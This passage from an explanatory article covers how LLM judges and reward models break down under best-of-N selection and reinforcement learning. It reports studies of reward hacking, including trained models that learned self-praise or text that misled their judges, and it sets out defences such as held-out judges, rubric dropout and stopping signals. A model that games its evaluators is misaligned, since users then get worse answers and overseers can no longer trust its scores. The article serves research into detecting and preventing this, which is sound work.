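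In practice, such declines seem to be uncommon when people only sample and select. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light tails. Gui and colleagues tested learned reward models on five tasks with checkable answers and 32 candidates per prompt, and the few clear failures were all in code generation. They also used four reward models to choose among up to 256 answers to maths problems. Accuracy did not clearly decline for any of the models when the input included the question. When the question was left out, one model's choices were most accurate with four candidates and 6 percentage points less accurate with 256. These results don't extend to larger numbers of candidates, because a fault in the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until there are about 1,000 candidates.

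### A good correlation and poor choices

The 0.6 in the example is a correlation among answers to the same question. Developers usually report the correlation across all questions, which can be much higher. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score, from 0 to 100, four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. All four answers came from Llama models, two of them from the same model with the same instructions. The study measured quality by a reference score stored with each answer.

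Across all the answers, the judge's scores correlated 0.47 with the reference scores. Within a prompt the correlation was only 0.27. Most of the variation was between prompts (74% for the judge and 81% for the reference), so, as with pooled translation scores, a judge could do well overall without being able to tell which of four answers is best. Landesberg measured the judge's choices by

recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − average quality) / (best quality − average quality).

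Recovery was 21.0%, and the judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, when guessing would succeed about 25% of the time. In the normal model, recovery equals the correlation within a prompt, which would be 27% here. Ties probably account for some of the difference, since the judge used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to two thirds of pairs. Five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts followed the same rule quite closely:

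| Judge | Correlation, all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Calibrating the scores with a correction that preserves their order raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery practically unchanged, because the same answer still comes first. Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly raised recovery from 21% to 61% on 7,000 pairs, although 500 of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer. In a stricter test that used four candidates and accounted for the computation used, comparing every pair did worse than scoring. The reference scores are only a stand-in for quality, so these figures measure agreement with those scores rather than benefit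 to users.

### Training on the scores

Training favours high-scoring texts much more strongly than choosing among samples does. In a common method, the assistant writes several answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and an update makes the above-average answers more likely. After hundreds of these updates, the assistant may mostly write texts that it would almost never have written before training and that nobody labelled.

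Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022, using a large reward model in place of people. It labelled comparisons for training smaller reward models, and they then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller ones. The large model's scores rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. For best-of-n selection, the true gain fitted

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities have moved from the original model's, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance. Normal errors alone would not produce a fall, so the smaller models must have had other kinds of error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate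 reward model.

LLM judges with detailed rubrics have the same problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. Either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) checked each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three leading models checked the same answers but was not used in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and counted how many all three panel models rejected.

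| | Weak judge, medicine | Weak judge, science | Strong judge, medicine | Strong judge, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel on the untrained model's answers | 83% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| New credits the panel rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge agreed with the panel on most criteria before training, but by the end of training most of the new credits it gave were wrong. Common mistakes included accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion or that only touched on the right topic. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

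Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) show more directly, in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, that training can amplify a known bias. They gave a small model a bonus for one irrelevant feature at a time, such as particular words or praise of its own answer. In six of eight combinations of bias and dataset, the feature spread while scores excluding the bonus stalled or fell. This began between training steps 68 and 478, and earlier for features that already tended to appear in good answers. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

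### What incomplete criteria do to a system

Even a judge that applies its rubric correctly can make a model worse in training if the rubric omits something. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model with the one trained on medical prompts using the strong judge. The panel's models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

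About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing every way it could mislead. The trained models wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues did not change the rubrics to test whether the imbalance caused this, and the evidence comes from models' judgements, not people's. But one would expect the same result if the company's criteria rewarded an answer for mentioning the warranty period, the exclusions and the repair service, and deducted nothing for padding.

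Human labels can have a similar effect. Hosking and colleagues found that raters gave more assertive texts higher scores, and they also compared how assertive different models were at a given level of rated quality. Llama 2 13B, trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, which had learned from preference scores in a different way. They call this result preliminary because the models differed in many other ways. Later experiments make the mechanism more plausible. In the self-praise experiment, rewarding a manner of writing spread that manner at the expense of quality, and in the rubric experiment, false claims increased after training. Neither experiment measured assertiveness, so they do not settle whether training on human labels caused the difference between the two models.

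### When the original labels stop being informative

The company's 200 labelled answers include about two from the top 1% of the judge's scores. If the company picks the highest-scoring of 100 candidates, the winner comes from that top 1% about 63% of the time. The judge's measured agreement with the labels therefore depends almost entirely on answers that the company will not send. As a rough rule, once the number of candidates approaches the number of labels, the labelled set contains only about one answer that scores as high as a typical winner, so overall agreement is very weak evidence of how well the judge rates the winners.

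Training can make an evaluator's agreement figure uninformative, even with thousands of labels. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model in place of people and trained smaller judges to match its scores. Two of these judges agreed equally well with the large model on a fixed test set (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86). Systems trained with one scored well with that judge but increasingly badly with the large model. Systems trained with the other scored increasingly well with both, but inspection of one system showed that it had learned to write text that misled the judges instead of answering the request. A third judge, which agreed even more closely with the large model (0.90) and had rubrics from it, did not prevent over-optimisation either.

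Low agreement with human labels on the original set is still a good reason to reject a judge. But if agreement there is high, it may not hold for a new system whose scores are above nearly all those in the labelled set, or when the judge's scores keep rising while those from an independent check do not.

### Defences

The most direct remedy is to label some of the selected answers. Gui and colleagues tested a version of this. They used half of the labelled data to check whether quality dropped among the highest-ranked answers and, if it did, to set a limit on the number of candidates. They used the other half to check whether the limit helped. The drop predicted where a limit would help about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy did. The company would therefore need to label selected answers as well as a random sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptable answers from 60%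 to 50%, it would need nearly 400 labels in each group. It would have to label again after further training, because the judge may then make mistakes that the previous round didn't expose.

Held-out evaluation is as useful during training as it is when fitting criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) checked a model every 20 steps with a stronger judge that was too expensive to use for training. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. With only the training judge's score, the model would have seemed to be improving. Most of these studies use stronger models in place of people, so they provide less evidence about human checks. Raters who overlook errors in confident prose, as Hosking's crowdworkers did, would be a poor check on a system that has learned to sound confident.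 The company also shouldn't use the held-out set to choose the winning version.

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites earlier studies in which combining reward models reduced over-optimisation, though one found that it did not eliminate the problem. But the misleading text in the experiment with reasoning judges also scored well with a different judge on a public benchmark. Similarly, one model that Wang and colleagues trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 when trained without the bonus, but scored slightly higher with the bonus on a general benchmark that used an LLM judge.

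Varying the criteria is a cheaper alternative. Yang and colleagues left out a random 30% or 50% of the rubric at each training step, so that no single criterion earned a reward every time. Leaving out half raised the average score that the stronger judge gave their largest model late in training, from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. The science score still fell from its peak, but by 16 points instead of 22. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair rubric defects before training starts.

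The company can also limit how far it optimises. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep a model close to its original behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early, and it did not prevent over-optimisation in the experiments with reasoning judges. Kwa and colleagues prove that it offers no guarantee when errors are heavy-tailed, because a model can raise its average reward enormously through a few outputs with extreme rewards while barely diverging from the original.

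A better limit depends on how much optimisation the labels can support. Aouad and colleagues argue that the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Beyond a K of about log M, further optimisation adds risk but little benefit. For best-of-N selection, K is close to log N − 1, so the number of candidates should grow no faster than the number of relevant comparisons. The gain in their experiments closely followed the predicted growth with M, but a model again supplied the preferences. Adding labels also brings diminishing returns. If the gain is proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 40%.

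Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. It compares the probability the model assigns to its own answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. The gap closes as the model learns to follow the rubric unprompted. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing about when the panel's scores peaked, and the two points were within 100 training steps of each other in all four main runs. But the signal cannot detect a fault in the rubric itself. With the strong judge, it kept improving to the end of training, even though the panel preferred the original model when it judged without the rubric.
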